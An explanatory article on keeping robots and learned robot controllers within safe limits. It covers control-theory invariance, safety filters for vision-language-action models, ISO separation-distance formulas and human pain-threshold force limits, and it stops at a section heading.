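# Safe Operating Limits for Robots and Embodied AI: Control Theory, Engineering and Regulation

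## What a safe operating band is

A safe operating band is the range of distances, speeds, forces and postures a robot must stay within. For example, a factory arm may have to keep a set distance from people, and a walking robot may have to keep its trunk within a few degrees of upright. Keeping a robot within this band is a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with controlling physical systems. The problem is old, but neural networks trained on examples increasingly control robots' motions, and nobody can work out on paper every command such a network might produce.

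*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits, both while the robot learns and while it operates. A safe robot can therefore still carry some risk. In the survey's terms, a hazard is a condition that may cause harm, such as a hand within reach of a moving arm, and risk is how likely and how severe the harm is. A constraint is a requirement on the robot, for instance that the tool must not touch the hand, and a violation is a failure to meet it. A safe operating band is a set of numerical constraints.

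### One arm and one person

As an example, a robot arm moves its tool in a straight line toward a person, who for now stands still. The arm's effective moving mass, which lumps together its moving parts and its load, is 10 kg, so in a collision the tool would act like a 10 kg object. Its top speed is 1 m/s. It can brake at no more than 2 m/s², which takes a force of 20 newtons. Its reaction time, the delay between something changing and the brakes acting, is 0.1 s.

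The arm's state at any instant consists of two numbers, the distance d from tool to person and the speed v toward the person. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the state as a collection of variables that suffices to characterize and predict the system's behavior. Distance alone would not suffice, since an arm half a metre away could be at rest or moving toward the person at full speed.

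The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. Here the distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the acceleration that the controller commands:

dd/dt = −v, dv/dt = u.

The motors and brakes limit u to between −2 and +2 m/s², assuming that the arm speeds up no harder than it brakes. Real systems also have disturbances, such as a worn motor, a draught or a load heavier than expected, which neither the controller nor the model accounts for. Hsu and colleagues write this in a general form, in which the next state is a function of the present state, the command and the disturbance.

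In this example, the distance may not fall below zero, where the tool would press into the person, and the speed may not exceed 1 m/s. The constraint set contains all the states that meet both limits. It accounts only for the present moment, so it can include states from which a collision is unavoidable. An arm 0.2 m from the person and moving toward them at 1 m/s breaks no limit, but it will collide with them because it travels 0.1 m before the brakes act and needs another 0.25 m to stop. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

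The controller still has to choose u. In open-loop control, it plays back a timed list of commands worked out beforehand, which works as long as nothing differs from the plan. With feedback, it measures the state repeatedly and chooses each command from the latest measurement, so it corrects errors as they arise. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook, calls this loop of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control. It also notes that feedback can carry sensor noise into the motion and that a badly designed loop can make a stable system unstable.

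### Why a stable robot can still hit someone

Control engineers usually ask first whether a control loop is stable. An equilibrium is a state the system stays in when left alone, such as a robot's tool at rest at its target. The equilibrium is stable if the system stays close to it after a small push. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior* calls it asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it over time.

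Checking this directly would mean following the motion after every possible push. In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round that. A marble in a bowl with some friction must end up at the bottom, and one can know this without computing its path, because its energy never rises. Lyapunov's method looks for any quantity V that behaves like the marble's energy. V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else nearby, and along every motion of the system it must satisfy

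dV/dt ≤ 0.

If such a V exists, the equilibrium is stable. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2010) apply this to a pendulum with friction, using its mechanical energy as V. The notes also state that there is no general method for finding V, and that a failed candidate does not prove the equilibrium unstable, since another might succeed.

The arm can have a V of its own. Let it start at rest 1.1 m from the person, with orders to move 1 m and stop 0.1 m short. Write r for the distance still to go to the target, and let the controller command

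u = 1.96 r − 1.4 v.

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the tool toward the target, and the second acts like a damper that resists motion. A real spring and 10 kg mass would have energy V = 5v² + 9.8r² joules, which changes at the rate dV/dt = −14v². This rate is never positive, so the target is a stable equilibrium. It is also asymptotically stable because the tool cannot come to rest anywhere else.

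Yet this controller drives the tool into the person. A motion of this kind overshoots its target by a fraction of the move that depends only on the damping ratio, ζ, which compares the strength of the damper with that of the spring. If ζ is 1 or more, a tool that starts from rest never passes the target. If ζ is less than 1, it does, and the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* gives the exact fraction as exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)). The arm's damping ratio is 0.5, so it overshoots by 16.3%. On a 1 m move that is 16 cm, and the person stands 10 cm beyond the target.

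In the full solution of the motion, the tool reaches the person about two seconds after the start, at roughly 0.25 m/s. Before contact, its speed peaks at 0.76 m/s, well under the limit, and the controller never commands more than 0.6 m/s² of the 2 m/s² of braking available. The Lyapunov function V falls from 9.8 joules to 0.4. Someone monitoring the speed, the braking and V would see nothing wrong until contact.

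These figures assume that the controller receives measurements without delay. If each measurement arrives 0.1 s late, the overshoot grows to about 20%. With a delay of a little over half a second, the same control law becomes unstable, and the swings grow instead of dying out. FBSwiki's summary mentions this danger of feedback, which can arise even when every component works correctly.

A designer would raise the damping, which for this move would remove the overshoot but slow the approach. However, stability concerns only how the robot behaves near its target, so a stable controller can still drive the robot into a person on the way there.

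Stability analysis can still contribute to safety. Hsu and colleagues point out that Lyapunov's method yields regions the system never leaves, and that any such region is safe if it contains no failures. The arm's tool can be at the person's position only if V is at least 9.8 × 0.1² = 0.098 joules. Since V cannot rise, a tool that starts at rest within 10 cm of its target can never reach the person. The stability proof therefore shows that the person is safe during short corrections near the target, but not during the 1 m move, which starts with a hundred times as much energy.

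A robot can also be safe without being stable, for example if it wanders inside its limits forever without settling. A robot that never moves breaks no limit, but it does nothing useful, so a useful band must also leave the robot enough freedom to do its work. Hsu and colleagues report milder cases of this problem from the early years of self-driving cars, when prototypes that could not find a safe enough gap in moderately busy highway traffic took the off-ramp instead.

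### Staying inside for good

The property that does capture "stays within limits" is forward invariance. A set C of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in C stays in C:

if x(0) is in C, then x(t) is in C for all t ≥ 0,

where x(t) is the state at time t. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, takes this as the definition of a safe autonomous system. The definition contains no target and does not ask the robot to settle anywhere. It asks only that the state never leave the set, so if every state in C respects the limits, the robot respects them for good. The same notion also goes by the name of positive invariance.

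A theorem by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo lets us verify that a state stays in a set for all time by checking only the set's boundary. The state has to cross the boundary to leave, so it stays inside if the motion at every boundary point is directed inward or along the boundary. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) states the theorem as an "if and only if", and *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) applies the same condition to robot policies learned from demonstrations.

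For the arm, the test applies at the edge of the constraint set, d = 0, where the distance changes at the rate −v. If the tool is moving toward the person there, the state leaves the set. No command can prevent this, because commands take time to change the speed. The constraint set is therefore not forward invariant under any controller. A controller can make a smaller set invariant, one that excludes the states in which the tool is too close to the person for its speed. Control theorists call a set controlled-invariant if some permitted choice of commands keeps the system inside it.

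Invariance also has to hold under disturbances, and the guarantee can be robust or probabilistic. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance up to a stated size, while a probabilistic one allows the system to leave the set with some small probability. Hsu and colleagues find a probabilistic guarantee adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where a rare mishap may be acceptable, but troublesome for self-driving cars, where rare events are often the fatal ones. A system with a probabilistic guarantee can also fail even when every assumption holds. Both kinds of guarantee apply only under stated conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain. One such condition is that the person stands still, which is not true in most workplaces.

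Running a robot many times cannot show that its state never leaves the safe set. Kim notes that a system that has succeeded in a million trials can fail on the next if nobody has proved invariance, and that demonstrations usually rest on between ten and a hundred trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that 50 trials without a failure still allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Trials are still needed to find out whether the model resembles the real robot, and they can expose a bad controller.

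### Commands that come without a formula

Everything above about the arm follows from a one-line control law. Embodied AI, meaning learned models that act through a physical body, replaces that law with a neural network. The main type is currently the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that can control whole humanoid robots "from feet to fingertips".

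*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA as having three parts. A visual encoder turns images into lists of numbers. A large language model combines these with the instruction and, in many systems, with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into commands. *RT-2* (2023), an early example, wrote its commands as text, as a chatbot does. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which encodes a single robot action. More recent models start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions. *CogACT2* (2026) produces 30 actions at a time this way.

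The network defines a probability distribution over the robot's next action, given its observations so far and its instructions. Training is usually by imitation. People steer robots through tasks by hand or by remote control, and an algorithm adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the actions those people took. The training data for *CogACT2* include 946,507 recorded episodes from a single robot model, totalling 2,376 hours. But the standard training objective that Li and colleagues give only rewards agreement with the demonstrations, and has no terms for distance, speed limits or people. If the demonstrators kept clear of people, the network will probably do so too in situations that resemble the recorded ones.

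Algebra gave the spring-and-damper law's overshoot to a tenth of a percent, but there is no comparable calculation for OpenVLA, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. Such models also don't always respond immediately to what happens around them. According to Gao and colleagues, π0, another VLA, carries out 0.5 to 0.8 s of planned motion before it plans again from a new image. At 1 m/s the example arm would travel 0.5 to 0.8 m in that time, more than the 0.35 m it needs to react and stop. Faster controllers and monitors may keep working in between, but the plan doesn't change unless something interrupts it.

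A robot's mistakes also have worse consequences than a chatbot's. Another program can withhold a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but Li and colleagues observe that no content filter can correct a robot's disregard of a safety zone after the fact. Developers therefore add safeguards outside the network. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about the dangers of an action before acting, and separate low-level systems step in when needed, for example to avoid collisions.

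A separate layer is useful because the network does not change the physics of the arm. However the command u was chosen, the distance still shrinks at the rate v and the brakes can still slow the arm at 2 m/s², so we can analyze the arm even if we can't analyze the policy. A safety filter relies on that analysis. It is a module that passes a controller's command if it is safe and otherwise changes it.

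### Theorems, standards and laws

Three kinds of statement bear on whether a robot is safe, and people often confuse them. A theorem establishes that a conclusion, such as forward invariance, holds whenever certain assumptions do. A technical standard, written by an expert body, sets measurable requirements for a kind of machine, and manufacturers can generally choose whether to follow it. A law imposes duties on the people and companies that make, sell or use the machine, and a court or an authority can enforce them.

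None of them can replace another. Kim shows that a theorem can be of little use when nobody checks its assumptions. He places a model with the same dynamics as the arm right at a wall and sends it toward the wall at the speed of light. A theorem that assumes a safe controller exists would still certify this system as safe. Gao and colleagues stress that conformity with standards must be judged on the whole integrated system under its operating conditions. A proof about one software module is therefore not enough to establish conformity.

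Most of the engineering follows from these distinctions. Designers first choose the limits, including how hard the robot may press wherever contact is allowed. They then compute the states from which the robot can still respect those limits, and add a filter that keeps a learned policy's commands within the limits. Some hazards need separate treatment because they can't be described as a distance; Gao and colleagues mention a household robot that mixes incompatible cleaning agents. Next, designers have to show that the sensors, computers and brakes used for protection fail rarely enough. They also have to find a way to stop the robot without causing harm, which is hard if it falls over when its motors lose power. The finished robot then has to meet the standards and the law.

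## Choosing what to limit and how far to keep from people

### Assessing the risk

Limits on a robot must be set for a particular job in a particular place, as ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for complete robot installations, notes (ISO, 2025). A robot handling a hot metal bolt poses different risks from one handling a large box of paper tissues, even if the task is otherwise the same. Designers therefore start with a risk assessment. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, sets out how to do one, and the robot standards build on it.

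The designers first decide what the machine is for, who will be near it and how much space it needs. Suppose the example arm carries parts to a bench, where a trained worker collects them while other staff walk past. The designers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as someone reaching in to free a jammed part. Then they list the hazards. The tool could strike someone or crush a hand against the bench, and the gripper could drop its load.

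Designers estimate how severe the harm from each hazard would be and how likely it is. Severity depends partly on the energy of the impact, and the arm's moving mass carries 5 joules at top speed. Under ISO 12100, likelihood depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether a person could still avoid the harm. Someone who sees the tool coming may step aside, but a worker whose hand is resting on the bench probably can't pull it away in time.

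If a risk is too high, designers must first try to remove it by changing the design. Safeguards, such as a scanner that triggers a stop, come second, and warnings and instructions come last. Design changes come first because a slower or lighter arm stays that way when a sensor fails or a worker ignores a sign. Halving the arm's top speed would cut its energy to 1.25 joules. It would also slow the work, so designers often keep some of the speed and rely on a safeguard.

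Choosing limits and distances takes a lot of judgement. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of German system integrators, the firms that install robots in factories. Of the implementation problems these firms reported, 43.8% related directly to risk assessment, which they found time-consuming and largely subjective.

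### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify which commands lead to hazards, since a list of hazards doesn't show this. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. In the previous section, for example, the spring-and-damper controller drove the tool into the person while every component worked correctly.

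Analysts using STPA list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of the controllers, showing the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, they then consider how the controller could create a hazard by failing to give it, giving it in the wrong circumstances, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or too late.

The example arm is moving at 1 m/s toward a person who is now walking toward it. If the controller never commands the brakes, perhaps because a pillar hides the person from the camera, the two collide. The limit for this hazard is a minimum distance between the arm and the person, below which the arm must be braking or at rest.

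The controller might also command the arm to speed up when the person is already close, so the arm needs a maximum speed for each distance. Even braking can be wrong if the tool has pinned a hand against the bench, because locked brakes will hold the hand there. Preventing injury in that case requires a limit on contact force.

The brake command might instead be right but arrive 0.1 s late. The person and the tool approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so the gap between them shrinks by another 26 cm during the delay. The designers therefore need an upper limit on reaction time. Finally, the controller might release the brakes too soon. The arm takes 0.5 s of braking to stop from full speed, and after 0.3 s it is still moving at 0.4 m/s. The brakes should stay on until the measured speed is zero, and the arm should then stay stopped while the person is too close.

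STPA's weakness is that analysts have to think of the circumstances themselves, and the method does not prove that they have thought of them all.

### The distance, term by term

The minimum distance is the hardest of these limits to set, because it depends on the others. Speed and separation monitoring is the usual way to enforce it: the robot slows down or stops early enough to be at rest before a person can reach it. ISO first published the formula in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. As *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports, the formula now stands in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, a binding part of that standard. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as

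S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

For the example arm and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Example arm |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 m |
| S_r | distance the arm travels before its brakes act | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | distance the arm travels while braking | 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m |
| C | distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
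| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | error in the robot's measured position | depends on the robot |

The first three terms add up to 1.31 m. If the person stood still, the distance would be only 0.35 m, so the person's walking accounts for almost three quarters of the 1.31 m.

The arm doesn't have to stop dead at 1.31 m, because a slower arm needs less room. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the formula round to give the highest permitted speed at a given distance S:

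v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² − 2a(C − S)) − aT − v_h.

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T is its reaction time, and C is the total sensing uncertainty. If C is zero, the example arm may move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.31 m away and at 0.5 m/s when they are 0.67 m away. It must already be at rest when they are 0.16 m away.

These figures assume that the person always walks straight at the robot. If the sensors also measure the person's velocity, the controller can predict how the gap will change while the arm stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that considering only the present distance would be unsafe, because the gap may shrink considerably during braking. Its method looks for the smallest gap over the whole stop, which can occur at the start, at the end of the reaction time, at standstill,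 or when robot and person are moving at the same velocity. If the person is walking away from the example arm at 0.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by only 11 cm before it widens again. A controller that relies on this prediction assumes that the person won't turn round during the 0.6 s the arm takes to stop.

### How the distance grows

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance, because both the person and the arm keep moving. An extra 10 cm of sensor uncertainty adds 10 cm. Weak brakes can add far more, because the arm travels further while stopping and the person has more time to walk towards it.

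*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case with all three problems at once. Reaction time grows by 60 ms, braking deceleration drops to 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensing uncertainty grows by 10 cm. The required distance rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, and weaker braking alone accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. A robot 2.0 m from a person would have been far enough away before but is now 0.86 m too close.

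The same changes would increase the distance for the example arm from 1.31 m to 2.27 m. The arm could brake this slowly even if its brakes worked properly. If it picked up a part 6.7 kg heavier than the designers expected, the same 20 newtons of braking force would slow the resulting 16.7 kg mass at only 1.2 m/s².

### A simpler rule for fixed safeguards

ISO 13855 covers the placing of safeguards, such as light curtains and laser scanners, around machines of every kind. Its long-standing rule is

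S = KT + C,

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C is how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. For the example arm, KT is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m, the same as S_h.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), a study of camera-based person detection, gives the allowance for light-beam systems as C = 8(d − 14), where d is the sensor's detection capability and both are in millimetres. A light curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick therefore needs another 128 mm, for a total of 1.09 m.

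That is less than the 1.31 m from the longer formula because the rule leaves out the robot's own travel. The distance is measured from the edge of a fixed danger zone, which suits a stationary press. For a robot arm, designers have to draw the zone around every point the tool could reach before it stops.

The current edition of ISO 13855 dates from November 2024. Its changes include a calculation of separation distances for mobile machinery when a person's direction of approach is unknown (SIST, 2025). DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the new basic rule as S = KT + D + Z. D is the distance a person can reach past the safeguard, and Z covers measurement errors and other supplements that the old rule did not spell out.

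DGUV applies the new rule to a 3D sensor mounted above a robot, with a total response time of 0.3 s. If the sensor can detect anything 55 mm thick, it will detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can go undetected, and the distance is 0.97 m. If it can only detect things 70 mm thick, it may miss a whole outstretched arm, and the distance rises to 1.45 m. With DGUV's allowances for the 55 mm sensor, the example arm's distance increases from 1.31 m to 1.80 m.

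### What the distance guarantees

If the robot starts braking as soon as a person comes within distance S, it will have stopped by the time they reach it. This holds only if the person moves no faster than assumed, the sensor detects them in time, and the robot stops as quickly as its designers calculated. Even then, the person can still walk into the stationary arm or any sharp part it is holding.

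The walking speed has some experimental support. DGUV describes a test in which 20 people worked at a real turntable beside a virtual robot, each completing 20 work cycles twice. The results confirmed both the 1.6 m/s walking speed and the 2 m/s hand speed. But people at an assembly task have little reason to run. CSA Group's description of the previous edition, *ISO 13855:2010*, states that that edition does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone who runs at the example arm at 3 m/s from 1.31 m away meets the tool after about a third of a second, while it is still moving at 0.5 m/s.

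Even a good sensor can miss a person who crawls under its detection zone. The zone usually starts some way above the floor so that the floor itself doesn't set it off. In another test that DGUV reports, 41 of 43 school pupils crawled under a zone that began 300 mm up, the greatest height that the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed. When the testers lowered it to 200 mm, only one pupil got through. The current edition sets 200 mm as the normal limit for a sensor used only to detect a whole body, and permits 300 mm only if the risk assessment justifies it.

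The manufacturer and the integrator are responsible for the stopping time. ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, lists functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance (ISO, 2025). Legged robots are a harder case because research on separation monitoring assumes that a robot's stopping behaviour is well understood. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a balancing humanoid violates that assumption.

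### What the distance costs

Keeping this far from people slows production. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of integrators reported that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

A larger protective zone lets the robot move faster, but more people enter it, and each one causes a stop. Shrinking the example arm's zone by 17%, from 1.31 m to 1.09 m, would cause fewer stops but reduce its permitted speed to 0.84 m/s. The best size therefore depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

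Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people went in two working factory cells over several shifts, then replayed those movements against different zone sizes to count the stops each would have caused. In one cell they proposed cutting the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. They published only aggregated results because of confidentiality agreements, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the new zones.

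Their camera only proposes zones. A safety engineer reviews each proposal before anyone uses it, and an existing laser scanner stops the robot. A mistake by the camera's neural network can lead to a poor proposal but can't disable the scanner. The two companies required this arrangement before allowing the installation. The researchers still found no other customers, because firms were reluctant to reopen a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test.

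Other developers use a learned model to decide when the robot slows or stops. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed soldering robot worked without fences on a live production line and made 108 electric motors in just over five hours. A neural network used laser scans to estimate which parts of the surrounding space contained a person or another obstacle. The robot slowed to 70% of its speed if something entered an outer zone and stopped if something entered an inner one.

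To estimate how much each rule would delay production, the researchers recorded the production of ten motors with workers nearby and replayed the data under different rules. The learned monitor lengthened production time by 9% compared with no safety stops. A conventional rule, which stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table, lengthened it by 23%. This comparison somewhat overstates the learned monitor's advantage, because the conventional rule had no slow-down zone, and slowing the robot delays production less than stopping it, whichever sensor is used.

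Kim and colleagues also tried a stop zone that changes size with the robot's speed, following the ISO formula, which led to an 11% loss. Their settings assume that the robot stops in 0.01 s, one-fiftieth of the example arm's stopping time, so a heavier or faster robot would need much larger zones. They present the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

### How fast a neural network sees a person

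A learned detector has to process each image before the robot can react, and the longer this takes, the farther the robot must keep from people. Bricher and Müller measured this delay for four kinds of neural network, using a colour and depth camera beside a robot that tightened screws on an engine block. Body recognition draws a box around the person, body segmentation traces their outline, pose estimation locates their joints, and body-part segmentation traces each part of the body separately.

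| Method | Longest delay measured | Distance walked in that time | Error in depth | Time per work cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | 0.370 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation | 0.559 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Pose estimation | 0.305 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part segmentation | 0.812 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | not given | not given | not given | 27.0 s |

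All four networks gave shorter cycle times than the laser scanner, the best of them by more than 15%. Body-part segmentation was the slowest to respond but tied for the shortest cycle time. Bricher and Müller attribute the networks' advantage to the scanner's very conservative allowance for intrusion.

The result doesn't apply to a robot that has to stop. Bricher and Müller left the braking distance out of the formula because the robot in this experiment only slowed to a speed at which contact was permissible. If the example arm had to wait 0.812 s before braking, it would need 3.16 m of separation instead of 1.31 m, even with a perfect measurement of the person's position.

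The experiment also had only one test subject and one task. In certain poses, body recognition failed to detect the person, and no separation distance can compensate for a missed detection. The delays in the table are the longest that Bricher and Müller recorded while measuring each network for five minutes, but the formula requires a delay that the system will never exceed.

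## Limiting force when contact is allowed

Speed and separation monitoring stops a robot before anyone can touch it, so it is little help when a person and a robot have to handle the same workpiece. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits, which depend on the part of the body and how the contact happens.

### Impact, clamping, force and pressure

An impact, or transient contact, is a short blow that pushes a body part away. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps the body part against something, like the hand pinned to the bench in the previous section. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that a collision typically starts as an impact and then turns into slower, sustained contact. ISO/TS 15066 counts contact as an impact if it lasts less than half a second. People can bear more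 force when contact is that short, so the specification doubles the limits for impacts, except at the skull and face.

Force is the total push, in newtons, and pressure is that push divided by the area of contact. A padded arm that pushes with 100 N over 20 cm² exerts a pressure of 5 N/cm², while the same force through a corner 5 mm square exerts 400 N/cm². According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limits for large or padded surfaces.

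### How much contact hurts

ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the onset of pain, on the assumption that pain begins before injury. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) describes the University of Mainz experiments behind its pressure limits. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers, at 29 points on the body. A machine pressed a square plunger with rounded edges against the skin, increasing the force by 5 N per second at most points. When the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, participants operated a switch that withdrew the plunger.

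Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the tip of the index finger the median was 58 N, but a tenth of the participants felt pain at 35 N or less, and another tenth felt none until at least 102 N. At the chewing muscle the median was only 15 N. The tests did little harm, causing 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. Muttray and colleagues conclude that the thresholds are safe limits for clamping healthy people, but don't readily apply to people who are ill.

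The researchers tested no children and excluded pregnant women, people with osteoporosis or clotting disorders, and anyone on painkillers. They also did not test the eyes, the larynx or women's chest muscles. These exclusions suit a factory better than a home. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, covers workplaces where public access is restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. ISO (2016) states that ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, so neither document sets limits for a household robot that bumps into a child.

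The specification's single limit is meant to be the third quartile of these varied thresholds, the value at which three quarters of participants have already reported pain. Contact at exactly that limit would therefore hurt most people slightly.

The Mainz plunger pressed slowly, so the experiments did not test impacts. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report German studies that did. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles in anticipation. A pendulum weighing roughly 6 or 16 kg then struck them at increasing speeds until they felt slight pain. At the breastbone, the resulting limits for a blunt object were 90 N for clamping and 110 N for impact. ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N and 280 N on the chest. The 110 N figure comes from only 20 people, but it suggests that doubling the clamping limit for impacts is too generous at the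 breastbone. At the fingertips, people tolerated more than twice as much force in an impact as in clamping.

The physicians ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there could make someone faint, so Behrens and Pliske estimated its limits from those of the chewing muscle. They also describe most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional, since the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published them.

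Other experiments support part of this criticism. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the ISO limits but became unbearable only above them, and very few participants had even minor bruises. The limits therefore seem too high to prevent all pain, but these results do not show that they permit serious injury. An exact correction is hard to justify because *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found that results differ considerably between studies with different contact conditions.

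Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 repeats the limits from ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* notes that the rules for power and force limiting are now a binding part of the standard, but Annex M is only informative. New limits may follow, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a project, begun in June 2025, for a separate standard on them.

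### From force to speed

ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple model for calculating how fast a robot arm may move without exceeding a force limit. Zanella and colleagues derive it step by step. In this model, the robot is a mass m_robot, the body part is a mass m_person, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v, and the person is at rest.

The spring reaches its greatest compression when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_robot v / (m_robot + m_person). The two masses then have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the spring has stored the difference:

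½ μ v², where μ = (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)⁻¹.

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k), so

½ μ v² = F²/(2k), which gives v = F / √(μk).

ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. With the example arm's 10 kg, μ is 8 kg. The limit for an impact is 280 N, so the highest permitted speed is

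v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s.

At its top speed of 1 m/s, the arm would strike with 447 N. It must slow down wherever it could hit someone's chest, so a 1 m move at constant speed would take 1.6 s instead of 1 s. With the 110 N force limit that Behrens and Pliske propose, the speed limit would drop to 0.25 m/s.

The arm must already be moving slowly when it touches someone. In this model, the force peaks 28 milliseconds after first contact, but the arm takes 100 milliseconds to react, so detecting the collision cannot reduce the peak force of the initial impact. Detection does help against clamping, because the robot has half a second to reduce its force below the lower limit. Padding reduces the initial impact force by acting as a second spring. A pad as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the permitted speed to 0.89 m/s.

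The formula uses the robot's speed relative to the person. Someone who walks into the arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds 0.63 m/s even if the arm is still, and no limit on the robot's own speed can prevent that. The formula also leaves out the weight of a robot that falls onto someone.

### Heavy tools, sharp tools and trapped hands

The same formula gives very different speeds for one arm, depending on what it holds and what it hits:

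| Contact | Reduced mass | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt tool | 8 kg | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, blunt tool, 6.7 kg heavier load | 11.8 kg | 280 N | 0.52 m/s |
| Chest, tip 5 mm square | 8 kg | 60 N | 0.13 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 0.57 kg | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, resting on the bench | 10 kg | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |

Extra robot weight has a limited effect on the speed allowed for chest contact, because the reduced mass can never exceed the person's 40 kg. Even a very heavy robot could move at 0.28 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a mass of only 0.6 kg, so the arm could hit a free hand at full speed because the hand would move out of the way. If the hand is on the bench, it can't move, and the arm's whole 10 kg acts on it.

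The arm has to move slowest with the sharp tip. The pressure limit at the breastbone is 120 N/cm² for clamping and 240 N/cm² for an impact. A tip 5 mm square has an area of 0.25 cm², so its impact force can't exceed 60 N. The pressure limit is stricter than the force limit whenever the contact area is smaller than about 1.2 cm².

Even 0.13 m/s may be too fast. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* points out that the Mainz study's design makes its pressure limits valid only for clamping by a semi-sharp part. Behrens and Pliske measured impacts with such a part and arrived at a limit of 90 N/cm² for the breastbone, which would reduce the speed to 0.05 m/s. These studies didn't include blades or needles, so designers can't use the limits to justify contact with them.

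A robot sold as safe for contact can become dangerous when someone changes its gripper. For this reason, the 2025 standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to BSI's edition, only an application, which includes the tool and the workpiece, can be collaborative.

### What happens when robots hit a force sensor

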